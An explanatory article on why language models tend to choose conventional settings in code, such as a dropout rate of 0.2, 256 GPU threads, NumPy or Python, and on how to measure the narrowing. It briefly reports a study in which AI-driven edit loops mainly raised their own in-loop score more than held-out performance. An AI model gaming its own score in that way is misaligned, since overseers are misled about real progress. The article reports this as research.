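# Why language models keep choosing conventional hyperparameters and code, and which prompts widen the choice

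## What it means for a model to fall back on a conventional setting

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, and people now use them to write a lot of code. A request for code almost never specifies everything the code needs, so the model chooses the rest, such as how fast a neural network should learn, how many examples it should process at once, and which library should draw the charts. It tends to choose the familiar values and tools of public tutorials, even where many others would work as well.

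Suppose a user asks a model for a small image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories. The user makes the same request in twenty separate conversations and never specifies the dropout rate. Eighteen or nineteen of the resulting programs set it to 0.2. This example is invented, but its details are ordinary. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reproduces an AI-written paper whose appendix lists a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 32 and dropout rates of 0.0, 0.2 and 0.5. An annotation beside the list reads "0.3 instead of 0.2". If the annotator was right, the appendix should have listed 0.3 but gave the more familiar 0.2.

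Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before a program or training run starts, whereas a network's weights change during training. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and the batch size sets how many examples go into one update. A conventional default is a value or tool common in public code and tutorials that a model gives when nothing in the task calls for it.

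### What dropout does, and why several rates work

A network with many units and little data can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random fraction of the units in each training step. This fraction is the dropout rate. With a rate of 0.2, a layer of 128 units has about 26 switched off for one training example and a different random selection switched off for the next. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They explained that a unit has to learn something useful on its own when it cannot rely on particular other units being present. After training, all the units stay on, and the network multiplies their outgoing weights by 0.8 in this example so that the next layer receives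 roughly the same input as it did during training.

Some papers and libraries specify dropout as the share of units dropped and others as the share kept, as Machine Learning Mastery's *A Gentle Introduction to Dropout for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* points out. A "0.8" in one source and a "0.2" in another can therefore be the same setting.

No single dropout rate is correct. Hinton and colleagues tried various rates and found that almost all of them improved performance on new data, though extreme values tended to do worse. In *Dropout*, a longer paper by much the same group, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained a network with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 2,048 units each on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and varied only the share of hidden units kept. Test error was flat when that share was between 0.4 and 0.8, so dropout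 rates from 0.2 to 0.6 worked about equally well.

A dropout rate of zero can also be sensible. With only 100 or 500 training images, Srivastava and colleagues found no improvement from dropout. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, quotes the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka as saying that modern language models rarely use dropout. For the twenty programs, an output is valid if it runs, stays within the allowed range and meets the stated task, whether or not it is common. By that standard, a classifier with a dropout rate of 0.35 is as valid as one with 0.2.

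### Where 0.2 comes from

In the first dropout paper, Hinton and colleagues applied the 20 per cent rate only to the input, blanking out a random fifth of the pixels in each image. They dropped half of the hidden units throughout. On MNIST, the best published result for a comparable network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

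The 2014 paper again reports that dropping 20 per cent of input units and 50 per cent of hidden units is often best. Its practical guide gives a range for hidden units, with typical dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.5 (expressed there as keeping 0.8 to 0.5 of the units), so 0.2 is at the low end of its advice for hidden layers. The guide links the choice of rate to the size of the layer, because a layer with a high dropout rate needs more units to begin with.

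The beginner quickstart tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, builds the kind of program in the example, an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer. It reaches about 98 per cent accuracy after five passes through the data. The tutorial applies `Dropout(0.2)` after the hidden layer, whereas the original experiments used 0.2 on the input, and it gives no reason for the value. An older version of the tutorial used the same rate after a hidden layer of 512 units, while the current one has 128. Keeping the rate unchanged for a layer a quarter of the size looks more like habit than tuning, although tuning may hardly matter for a task this easy.

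This shows how a number can become standard for beginners' image classifiers without anyone demonstrating that it works better than nearby values, though it doesn't prove that language models learned 0.2 from that page.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes a dropout rate the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time, with no separate step for choosing the value. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The sampling software then uses those probabilities to draw one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

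Temperature is a setting that changes how the scores become probabilities. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. As T approaches zero the top token wins every draw.

Suppose a model has written `Dropout(0.` and the next digit is 2 with a probability of 90 per cent, 5 with 5 per cent, 3 with 3 per cent and 1 with 2 per cent. At temperature 1, about eighteen of twenty generated programs would use a dropout rate of 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the probability of that rate rises above 99 per cent. At temperature 2, it falls to about 64 per cent, or about thirteen programs in twenty.

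Raising the temperature also affects tokens where only one choice is right, because the same temperature usually applies to every token in the program. Suppose the next token must be a closing bracket, which has a probability of 99.9 per cent, and a thousand wrong tokens split the remainder evenly. At temperature 2, the bracket's probability drops to about one half, and the program will probably not run.

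The probabilities come from training, which usually has more than one stage. A base model has been trained only to predict the text in a very large collection. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or graders prefer. Nearly everyone who asks for a classifier in a chat window is using an instruction-tuned model. Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from the text and how much from the later training.

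### Mode collapse

A model shows mode collapse when its repeated answers concentrate on one or a few options even though many are valid. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing images in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output.

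Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses both names. It describes complete collapse as rare in practice and partial collapse as common, in which a generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. Training should find a generator that does well against the best possible discriminator. The tutorial suggests that collapse may occur because training effectively reverses this order and optimizes the generator against a fixed discriminator. The generator then does best by mapping every random input to the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

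Text prediction involves no such contest, so the explanation does not apply to language models, even though the name is used for them. The term also differs from model collapse, the decline that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) connects the two in image generation by showing that the loss of variety in one generation of models gets worse when the next generation trains on its output.

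People began applying the phrase "mode collapse" to language models largely because of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus that the AI safety company Conjecture published in November 2022. A later reviewer thought popularizing the phrase was the post's biggest contribution. The post compares two OpenAI models of the time, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the tuned model gave nearly the same reply each time, often with more than 99 per cent probability on a single token, while the base model's replies varied widely.

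The post's random-number test is closer to the dropout case, because the answer is again a number and many numbers are valid. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model, text-davinci-002, usually had 97, 33 or 42 as its top choice, and gave that choice between about 10 and 70 per cent of the probability, depending on the prompt. Small changes in wording usually didn't change the top choice. The two models may differ in more than tuning, because janus suspected that text-davinci-002 was built on another base model, code-davinci-002, though that model's random numbers looked much like davinci's.

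janus also tried the obvious remedy. On the question about bugs, raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced word salad. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an entry on the writer Gwern's website, goes further and calls temperature useless for models in this state. It also suggests why the problem persists: each answer looks good by itself, and the loss of variety shows only across many of them. A user who asks for one classifier sees a perfectly reasonable 0.2.

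The post's original title attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding answers that match people's preferences. janus later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI then described the method as ordinary fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had given the top mark. The observations stand, but they are not evidence that RLHF caused this model's behaviour. The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse, because the post also includes cases from models that had gone through it.

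Researchers have since applied the term to code. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a language model repeatedly edits a training program, runs it and keeps the edits that improve a score. Over 500 rounds, the edited lines stayed as varied as ever, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 did little to prevent this decline.

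### Best, common, or the only answer available

A model that writes nineteen programs with a dropout rate of 0.2 may be choosing the best value for the task, in which case the repetition is desirable. If so, the rate should change when the user changes the data or the size of the network so that another rate works better. This explanation is weak for dropout, because 0.2 had no real advantage over 0.4 on the network in the 2014 experiment. In their study of loops, He and colleagues considered the same possibility, that a model that settles on a few kinds of edit might have found the ones that work. But by round 300 the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests, so much of what the loop had settled on mainly raised its own score.

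The model may instead give 0.2 because that is what usually follows `Dropout(` in programs of this type. It then keeps giving 0.2 when the task changes in ways that should affect the rate, although it will give another valid rate if a user asks for one. The common value is often also the best one, since people copy what works.

A model may also be unable to vary its answer under the conditions of the request. This is trivially true at temperature zero. The harder case is a model that keeps returning to 0.2 even though the user has asked for something else and the temperature is as high as it can go before the code breaks. Even then, "unable" may be too strong, because whether a model varies its answer can depend on how the request is written. janus got a fairly even spread of numbers from text-davinci-002 with one prompt, which had the model imitate a Python interpreter running a random-number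 command. With that prompt, the tuned model did better than davinci. Most of the benefit disappeared when the same code was placed inside a chat format.

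## How to measure whether a model's choices have narrowed

Measuring narrowing takes many requests for the same program and a count of the answers, in these steps:

1. Fix the prompt and the model version.
2. Make repeated calls, each in a fresh conversation.
3. Extract the setting from each program automatically.
4. Discard the invalid programs and count them.
5. Compute the measures.
6. Vary the task and see whether the answers change with it.

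The same steps work for any other choice that a script can read from code, such as which library a program imports.

### One prompt, one model version

Every call needs the same prompt, because words irrelevant to the task can change the answer. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave models programming tasks with several valid algorithms and added short pieces of context to the prompts, some of them deliberately irrelevant, such as a team name or a colour theme. On a Fibonacci task, 35 per cent of programs used a particular memory-saving algorithm when the prompt had no added context, compared with between 68 and 84 per cent when it included an irrelevant label.

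Coding assistants add their own context, such as open files and hidden instructions, so it is safer to call the model directly through its programming interface. The record of each test should include the date, the exact model version, the temperature and whether the model reasons before it answers. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025) used dated versions of OpenAI's models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with reasoning turned off gave 42 every time it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

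Repeated calls are necessary even at temperature zero. Narula and colleagues ran 5,674 combinations of model, task and context at that temperature, usually five times each, and 16.5 per cent of them produced more than one algorithm.

If the prompt lists the options, their order can affect the choice. When Gu and colleagues asked models to pick from "left, right, up, down, fire" with equal probability, the models favoured "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models favoured "left" and "right". An experimenter who lists dropout rates in a prompt should therefore shuffle them between calls and keep everything else fixed.

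### A fresh conversation for every call

Asking for 200 dropout rates in one chat is cheaper than making 200 separate calls, but it doesn't measure the same thing, because the model sees its earlier answers and they affect the later ones. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on random numbers, not code. Each of eleven models drew 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, once in a single response and once in 1,000 separate calls. In a single response, the median model passed a statistical test on 7 per cent of the distributions and the best model on 40 per cent. In separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed the test on none of the distributions.

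Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro came fairly close to an even spread over the digits 0 to 9 when the prompt included all its earlier answers, but it tended to avoid the digits it had just given. If a model picks dropout rates the same way, asking repeatedly in a single chat would make it look more varied than it is for users who each ask once. The 200 answers would also depend on one another, while the error estimates below require independent answers.

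Another shortcut is to read the model's probabilities for the digit after `Dropout(0.` instead of sampling. These probabilities apply only to the exact text before the digit. Gu and colleagues mostly avoided this method because a model that reasons first may have settled on a value before it writes the answer. The probability of that value can then be close to 100 per cent in every call, even if the value differs from call to call.

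### Extracting the setting and counting failures

A text search for `Dropout(0.` misses programs that store the rate in a variable first. Parsing the code into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, is more reliable, as is building the network and reading the rate from the layer. Programs that have two dropout layers with different rates need a rule set in advance. A program with no dropout layer counts as having a rate of zero. The script also has to convert any rate given as the share of units kept to the share dropped.

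Someone should also check a sample by hand. Narula and colleagues used syntax trees to recognize algorithms, which is harder than reading a number, and their classifier was right for 87 of 100 sampled programs. It labelled 5.2 per cent of all outputs "unknown", which the researchers reported separately and left out of the algorithm shares.

Measures of variety need to account for invalid programs. A dropout rate of 1.5 is unusual and would raise most of these measures, but the program will not run. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. In one comparison of three Llama 3.1 models, a standard similarity measure ranked the base model as the most varied, although very few of its programs ran. Across the study, instruction-tuned models produced more programs that both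 ran and behaved differently from one another.

That count still mixes validity with variety, since a model with more programs that run has more chances to produce a second kind. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from models trained on preferences than from models trained only on example answers. A measurement should therefore include the share of valid outputs and, separately, the variety among them.

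### The measures

Suppose that 200 calls produce 200 valid classifiers with the dropout rates below. Both these counts and the reference shares are invented.

| Dropout rate | Count | Share (p) | −p log₂ p | Reference share (q) | Difference between p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 74% | 0.32 | 30% | 44 points |
| 0.3 | 32 | 16% | 0.42 | 20% | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 14 | 7% | 0.27 | 25% | 18 points |
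| 0.5 | 6 | 3% | 0.15 | 25% | 22 points |

The top-value share is the fraction of answers that give the most common value, here 74 per cent. It is easy to understand but doesn't show how the other answers are spread.

Entropy takes all the shares into account:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Shannon entropy is zero when every answer is the same and 2 bits when four values are equally common. The fourth column adds up to 1.16 bits.

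The effective number of options is 2^H, the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy. Here it is about 2.2, although four different values appeared. Lee and colleagues apply this measure to algorithms, but they calculate the entropy with natural logarithms and raise e to that power, which gives the same number.

Other papers use "effective number" for a different formula. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 / Σ p_i², which gives less weight to rare answers and comes to 1.73 in the example. It also reports 1 − Σ p_i², the probability that two randomly chosen valid answers differ, which is 42 per cent in the example.

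Total-variation distance compares the answers with a reference distribution:

D = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

The differences in the last column add up to 88 points, so the distance is 0.44, meaning that 44 per cent of the answers would have to change to match the reference. This measure treats 0.3 and 0.5 as equally far from 0.2. Zhao and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which accounts for how far apart the values are. In the example it is 0.088, the average amount by which the dropout rates would have to move.

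For settings such as the learning rate, the results also depend on how values are grouped. Counting 0.001 and 0.00101 as separate options would inflate the entropy, so the groups should be set before counting.

### How many calls are enough

With 200 calls, the 95 per cent interval for the share of calls giving the most common value is roughly 0.74 ± 1.96 √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 68 to 80 per cent. If 15 of 20 calls gave 0.2, the interval would be about 53 to 89 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a mild preference from near-total collapse. A value with a true share of 3 per cent has a better than even chance of not appearing in 20 calls.

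Small samples also inflate the measured distance from a reference. A model that sampled exactly according to the reference shares in the table would still show an average distance of about 0.15 after 20 calls and 0.05 after 200.

Narula and colleagues calculated that their individual comparisons had only a 25 to 44 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points. With five runs, one different answer changes a share by 20 points, so some of the smaller shifts they counted may be noise. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the largest shifts.

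The number of distinct values grows with the number of calls, so a comparison between models needs equal samples. Lee and colleagues calculate how many distinct options a random subset of K answers would contain on average:

DA@K = Σ [1 − C(N − s_i, K) / C(N, K)]

Here N is the number of valid answers, s_i is the number that use option i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, ten answers drawn at random from the 200 would contain about 2.6 different dropout rates on average.

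More calls make the estimate more precise, but they may not turn up more options. d'Aliberti and colleagues used Python problems that had several hundred valid answers on average. They called GPT-5.6 Sol 512 times for each problem, and it found between one and four of the valid answers.

### What to compare the answers with

Wong (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models* that diversity is meaningful only relative to a set of acceptable answers. There are three primary colours but five even digits, so the same variety score would mean different things when a model is asked to name one of each. Entropy also can't distinguish a model that can produce several good answers from one that is merely uncertain.

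One possible reference is public code, which shows whether a model chooses 0.2 more often than programmers do. But if most public classifiers copy the same tutorial, a model that reproduces their habits will score well. If the public shares were 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, in the order of the table, the distance would fall from 0.44 to 0.05, but the effective number would stay at 2.2.

Expert practice is a better reference if the experts had the same task. Lee and colleagues compared models' solutions to programming-contest problems with human ones, and so did *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026). But Lee and colleagues found that people converge too, since most human solutions to the introductory problems used the same algorithm. For dropout, a researcher would probably have to give practitioners the same brief and collect their choices.

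The third option is the set of values that perform well, which the researcher finds by training the network at each candidate rate. This option comes closest to showing whether the model overlooks workable settings, but it doesn't determine what share each value should have in the reference. Giving the values equal shares is convenient, though the shares then depend on which values the researcher tests. In the 2014 dropout experiment, rates from 0.2 to 0.6 worked about equally well. If the reference gives 20 per cent each to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the distance in the example becomes 0.61.

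The right reference depends on the purpose. The performance-based reference is worth the extra computing for a user who wants to know whether the model leaves out good options. Public code is more useful for studying whether a model's choices are narrower than those in its likely sources.

### Does the answer follow the task?

A high top-value share may only mean that one value suits the task. To check, a researcher can change something that should affect the dropout rate and repeat the 200 calls. The new prompt might specify a hidden layer of 2,048 units instead of 128, or only 500 training images, a size at which Srivastava and colleagues found no benefit from dropout.

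Total-variation distance also works for comparing the two batches. With shares like those in the table, two batches from the same prompt would differ by about 0.05 by chance. A similar distance after the task changes suggests the model is not adjusting the rate. A third batch with an irrelevant change, such as a new project name, is a useful control.

A model can give nearly the same answer each time it gets a particular prompt and still change that answer to suit the task. For a program that visits every node of a tree, Narula and colleagues got recursive code in 89 per cent of outputs when the prompt stressed readability and in none when it stressed saving memory. The change makes sense because recursion can use a lot of memory on a deep tree. If a model suggests a different dropout rate when the task changes, that shows only that it responded to the change, and the researcher still has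 to train the networks to learn whether the new rate is better.

### Text, algorithm and number

Variety in text, algorithm and numerical settings needs to be counted separately, because two classifiers can differ in every line of code and both use a rate of 0.2, or match in everything except the rate.

Text measures usually compare short runs of words or symbols, so they count renamed variables as variety. Shypula and colleagues avoided this in their measure of code structure by giving all variables standard names before comparing syntax trees. They also ran the programs and counted two as different if their outputs differed. Comparing outputs works for open-ended tasks, but when a task fixes the correct output, all correct programs count as the same.

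These measures can move in opposite directions. Compared with training on example answers alone, preference training reduced variety in the text and structure of code but increased the number of valid programs with different behaviour.

Lee and colleagues counted algorithms by having a language model explain pairs of programs and judge whether both used the same algorithm, then grouping the matches. The count therefore depends on the model's judgments. Narula and colleagues instead wrote syntax-tree patterns for each algorithm, which is more consistent but requires writing new patterns for every new task.

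Jangra and Muresan trained a small model to score how similar two programs are, and combined the scores into a Vendi score. The Vendi score is e raised to the entropy (in natural logarithms) of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, after dividing the matrix by the number of programs. If every pair of programs is either identical or completely different, the score equals the effective number above. Two partly similar programs count as less than two options.

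The measured narrowing also depends on how finely solutions are compared. Jangra and Muresan took two different human solutions to each problem and checked whether a set of ten other programs included a match for both. The sets came either from other humans or from Gemma 4 31B, which they prompted to produce a different solution each time. When the two solutions differed in overall approach, Gemma's sets matched both on 61 per cent of problems and the human sets on 70 per cent. When they differed only in data structure, the figures were 23 and 80 per cent.

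None of these methods is suited to measuring how much dropout rates vary. Changing the rate from 0.2 to 0.35 leaves the algorithm the same and barely alters the text, so the rates need to be counted separately.

Combinations of settings may need their own effective number. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two learning rates and evenly between two batch sizes. Each setting has an effective number of two, but the pair has four if the model chooses them independently and only two if it always uses each learning rate with its own batch size.

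## What has been measured in generated code

No published study appears to have counted the dropout rates in classifiers written by language models. The example of twenty programs that nearly all use 0.2 therefore rests on anecdotal evidence, such as the annotated appendix in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Researchers have measured narrowing in related choices, including the settings of GPU programs, the libraries and languages a model picks, and the hyperparameters an agent tries while tuning a network.

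### Learning rates and random seeds

The closest direct test is in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, where Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025) showed models the results of earlier training runs and asked for the learning rate that would most improve accuracy. Each model got the same prompt ten times. Small models gave widely scattered rates and sometimes irrelevant text, while larger models gave only a few different values.

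Naphade and colleagues treat the scatter as a fault because they want a model that tunes reliably. The prompt contained evidence about which rates had worked, so the larger models' answers may agree simply because those models tuned well. Ten answers per model is also a small sample.

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and fixing it makes a program give the same "random" results each time. Programmers often use 42. When Gu and colleagues let models write and run Python to draw random numbers, the code was similar from run to run and always called the same function, but it typically set no seed, so their test doesn't show which seeds models prefer. Outside code, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that 42 was most often the top answer when instruction-tuned models picked a number from 1 to 100. Models may plausibly favour 42 as a seed too, but that paper didn't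 measure seeds.

### Threads and tiles in GPU kernels

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of settings in generated code. It examines kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once.

A kernel divides its work among threads, each handling a small part of the data. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the threads in a block share a small amount of fast memory. If one block handles a row of 16,384 numbers, 256 threads process 64 numbers each, while 1,024 threads process 16 each. On a short row, most of those 1,024 threads would have no numbers to process.

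Kernels that multiply matrices also use tiles, which are rectangular pieces of each matrix. Reading from the GPU's main memory is slow, so the kernel copies one tile of each matrix into fast memory, does all the multiplications that need those two tiles, and then loads the next pair. With square tiles 32 numbers wide, the kernel uses each number 32 times after loading it. Tiles 64 wide halve the loading, but they take up more fast memory and leave fewer blocks of work to spread across the chip.

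The best values for these hyperparameters therefore depend on the size of the input.

### Which settings recurred

Redko and colleagues asked two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, for kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. The kernels had to perform one of three operations:

- softmax, which turns scores into probabilities
- multiplication of two matrices, one of them transposed (with its rows and columns swapped)
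- a convolution, a standard step in image networks, fused with four further steps.

For each operation, the researchers specified ten input sizes and collected 20 kernels per size at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Every prompt contained reference code that stated the input size. One version of the prompt also ended with an instruction to optimize mainly for that size.

The extra instruction had no visible effect on the settings or on the share of correct kernels. The same values kept recurring, as these shares for all ten sizes together show:

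| Operation | Recurring setting | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 256 threads per block | 36.0% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Softmax | 256 input elements per block | 36.5% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| Matrix multiplication | Tile size 32, dimension K | 27.5% | 27.5% | 25.5% |
| Matrix multiplication | Tile size 32, dimension M | 27.0% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Matrix multiplication | Tile size 32, dimension N | 27.0% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
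| Fused convolution | 256 threads per block | 82.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

The clearest case is the fused convolution, where about four in five kernels used 256 threads at every temperature tested. Most of the other shares also changed by only a few percentage points. The share of softmax kernels with 256 threads rose with temperature, although a flatter distribution should have lowered it. With 20 kernels at each of ten sizes, that rise may be mostly noise.

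For matrix multiplication, Redko and colleagues write that three values cover up to 78 per cent of the kernels. These are a tile size of 32 in each of the three dimensions, and their shares in the table add up to between 77 and 82 per cent. But the sum equals the proportion of kernels covered only if no kernel uses 32 in more than one dimension. A tiled kernel usually sets all three tile sizes, so many of the same kernels may be counted in all three shares. The proportion with any tile size of 32 could then be little more than a quarter.

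The share of kernels that gave correct results was nearly the same at every input size, so a user who checked only for correct results would find nothing wrong with the generic settings. The evidence that the models disregarded input size is that the same settings recurred and the models did not respond to the extra instruction. The steady pass rate is not evidence of this, because kernels tuned separately for each size should also be correct at every size.

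### What the fixed settings cost

One explanation for the repetition is that 256 threads and tiles of 32 are simply good choices on any input. Redko and colleagues tested this by keeping the algorithm of each kernel fixed and timing different thread counts and tile sizes. Some of their results were:

| Operation | Input size | Common setting | Fastest setting | Time relative to fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
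| Softmax | 32 × 512 | 256 threads | 64 threads | 1.01 |
| Softmax | 256 × 4,096 | 256 threads | 256 threads | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 1,024 × 16,384 | 256 threads | 1,024 threads | 1.76 |
| Matrix multiplication | 32 × 32 × 32 | Tiles 32/32/32 | Tiles 16/8/64 | 1.03 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 | Tiles 32/32/32 | Tiles 32/64/16 | 1.66 |
| Matrix multiplication | 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | Tiles 32/32/32 | Tiles 64/64/64 | 1.67 |

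In seven of the twelve timed combinations of operation and input size, the common setting was within about 3 per cent of the fastest. In the other five, all with larger inputs, it took 1.32 to 1.76 times as long as the fastest.

More repetition did not mean a larger slowdown. The most repeated setting, 256 threads for the fused convolution, came within 3 per cent of the best time at all three sizes tested. The common tile sizes for matrix multiplication were repeated less often but caused much larger slowdowns. Those slowdowns apply only to kernels that use the common tile sizes, and perhaps most of the generated kernels did not, so the average slowdown is unknown.

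In a further test, the researchers fixed the code for nine matrix multiplications and nine softmax workloads, so gpt-oss-120b only had to search for fast settings, with 50 trials per workload. They compared it with Optuna-TPE, a classical search algorithm, meaning one that doesn't use a language model, from the Optuna software library. TPE separates earlier trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings that resemble the good ones.

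Optuna-TPE found a faster setting than the model on 14 of the 18 workloads. Two evenly matched methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. On average, the model's best settings took 8 per cent longer than Optuna-TPE's for matrix multiplication and roughly 23 per cent longer for softmax.

The model also tried a narrower range of values than Optuna-TPE. For softmax, 84 per cent of the thread counts it proposed were in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14 per cent for Optuna-TPE. In one tile dimension of the matrix multiplications, its proposals had a standard deviation of 27.5, against 68.5 for Optuna-TPE. But the two methods varied the softmax tile size equally, and the thread count for matrix multiplication almost equally. The narrow range may not be due to a preference for familiar values, because a model can also narrow its search by staying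 close to its best result so far. The same researchers saw this when models searched for the minimum of unknown functions.

Another of their experiments used KernelBench, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. Three models, the two above and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved kernels over several rounds in TVM IR, the internal language of the TVM compiler. At the original input sizes, the models did about as well as MetaSchedule, TVM's own search tool. The researchers then shrank the inputs, for example from matrix dimensions of 2,048, 8,192 and 4,096 to 128, 512 and 256. At the smaller sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

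Redko and colleagues suggest that the models' usual settings suit larger input sizes, which are more common. Their own timings give this little support, because those settings slowed the code by at most 3 per cent on the smallest inputs. But the timings used CUDA and different input sizes, so they don't rule out the explanation.

### The same few libraries

Library choices can be counted, as numeric ones can, because a Python program names the libraries it imports. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

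The first test used 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems. None of the task descriptions named a library from the benchmark's own solution, and each model answered every task three times. All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts.

Across all the tasks, each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries. The benchmark's own solutions to these tasks use 34, so the models' choices were not narrow by that standard. Twist and colleagues still see a lack of diversity, because more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads.

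Of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, about 35 to 45 per cent, depending on the model, had a benchmark solution that didn't use it. One of these tasks asks for the averages of some short lists of integers, which Python can calculate without an external library. Importing NumPy for these tasks wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the benchmark's solution is only one valid answer and the prompt told the models to use at least one external library.

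The researchers tried three other prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder to see whether that instruction had caused the pattern. When the prompt made external libraries optional or didn't mention them, the models still used the same libraries most, sometimes even more than before. When the prompt asked for only Python's standard library unless another was strictly necessary, both models imported fewer libraries, but the ones they did import came from the same group.

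### Choices for a new project

Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five Python projects. For some projects, the answers barely varied. For a web scraper, a program that collects data from web pages, all eight models used BeautifulSoup and Requests in every answer. For a database project, seven models used SQLAlchemy in all 100 answers and the eighth used it in 99.

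The models' choices varied more in other projects. Across the models, Flask appeared in 88 per cent of the web servers and the newer FastAPI in 9 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask. The researchers also list libraries that seemed out of place, such as TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, which Qwen-2.5-Coder used in a database project in only one answer out of 100.

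The mismatch was clearer for programming languages. The researchers wrote five project descriptions for which they considered Python a poor choice, mainly because the programs had to be fast. They tested eight models, and Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors, in any answer. For a trading platform that had to respond with minimal delay, five of the eight models wrote Python every time.

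Python is arguably a sensible language for a first draft, but the models could name more suitable languages when asked directly. The researchers separately asked them to rank the best languages for each project, and the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. For the trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and the eighth ranked Rust first.

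The models did respond to some differences between tasks. On five of six sets of short programming problems, every model used Python for at least 93.5 per cent of the tasks. On the sixth, AixBench, whose tasks come from comments in Java programs, the models used Python for between 39 and 78 per cent, although the descriptions never mentioned Java.

Changing the prompt strongly affected which programming language the models chose. The researchers repeated the five projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, adding one of three instructions: to think step by step about the language, to double-check the reasoning for its choice, or to list the best languages first. With these instructions, the top-ranked language was the most common choice in 23 of 30 combinations of model, project and instruction.

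A prompt could make the model's choice more suitable without making it more varied. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini went from Python in every answer to C++ in every answer when it had to first list the best languages. When told to double-check, it used C++ in 66 per cent of answers and Go, Rust or Python in the rest.

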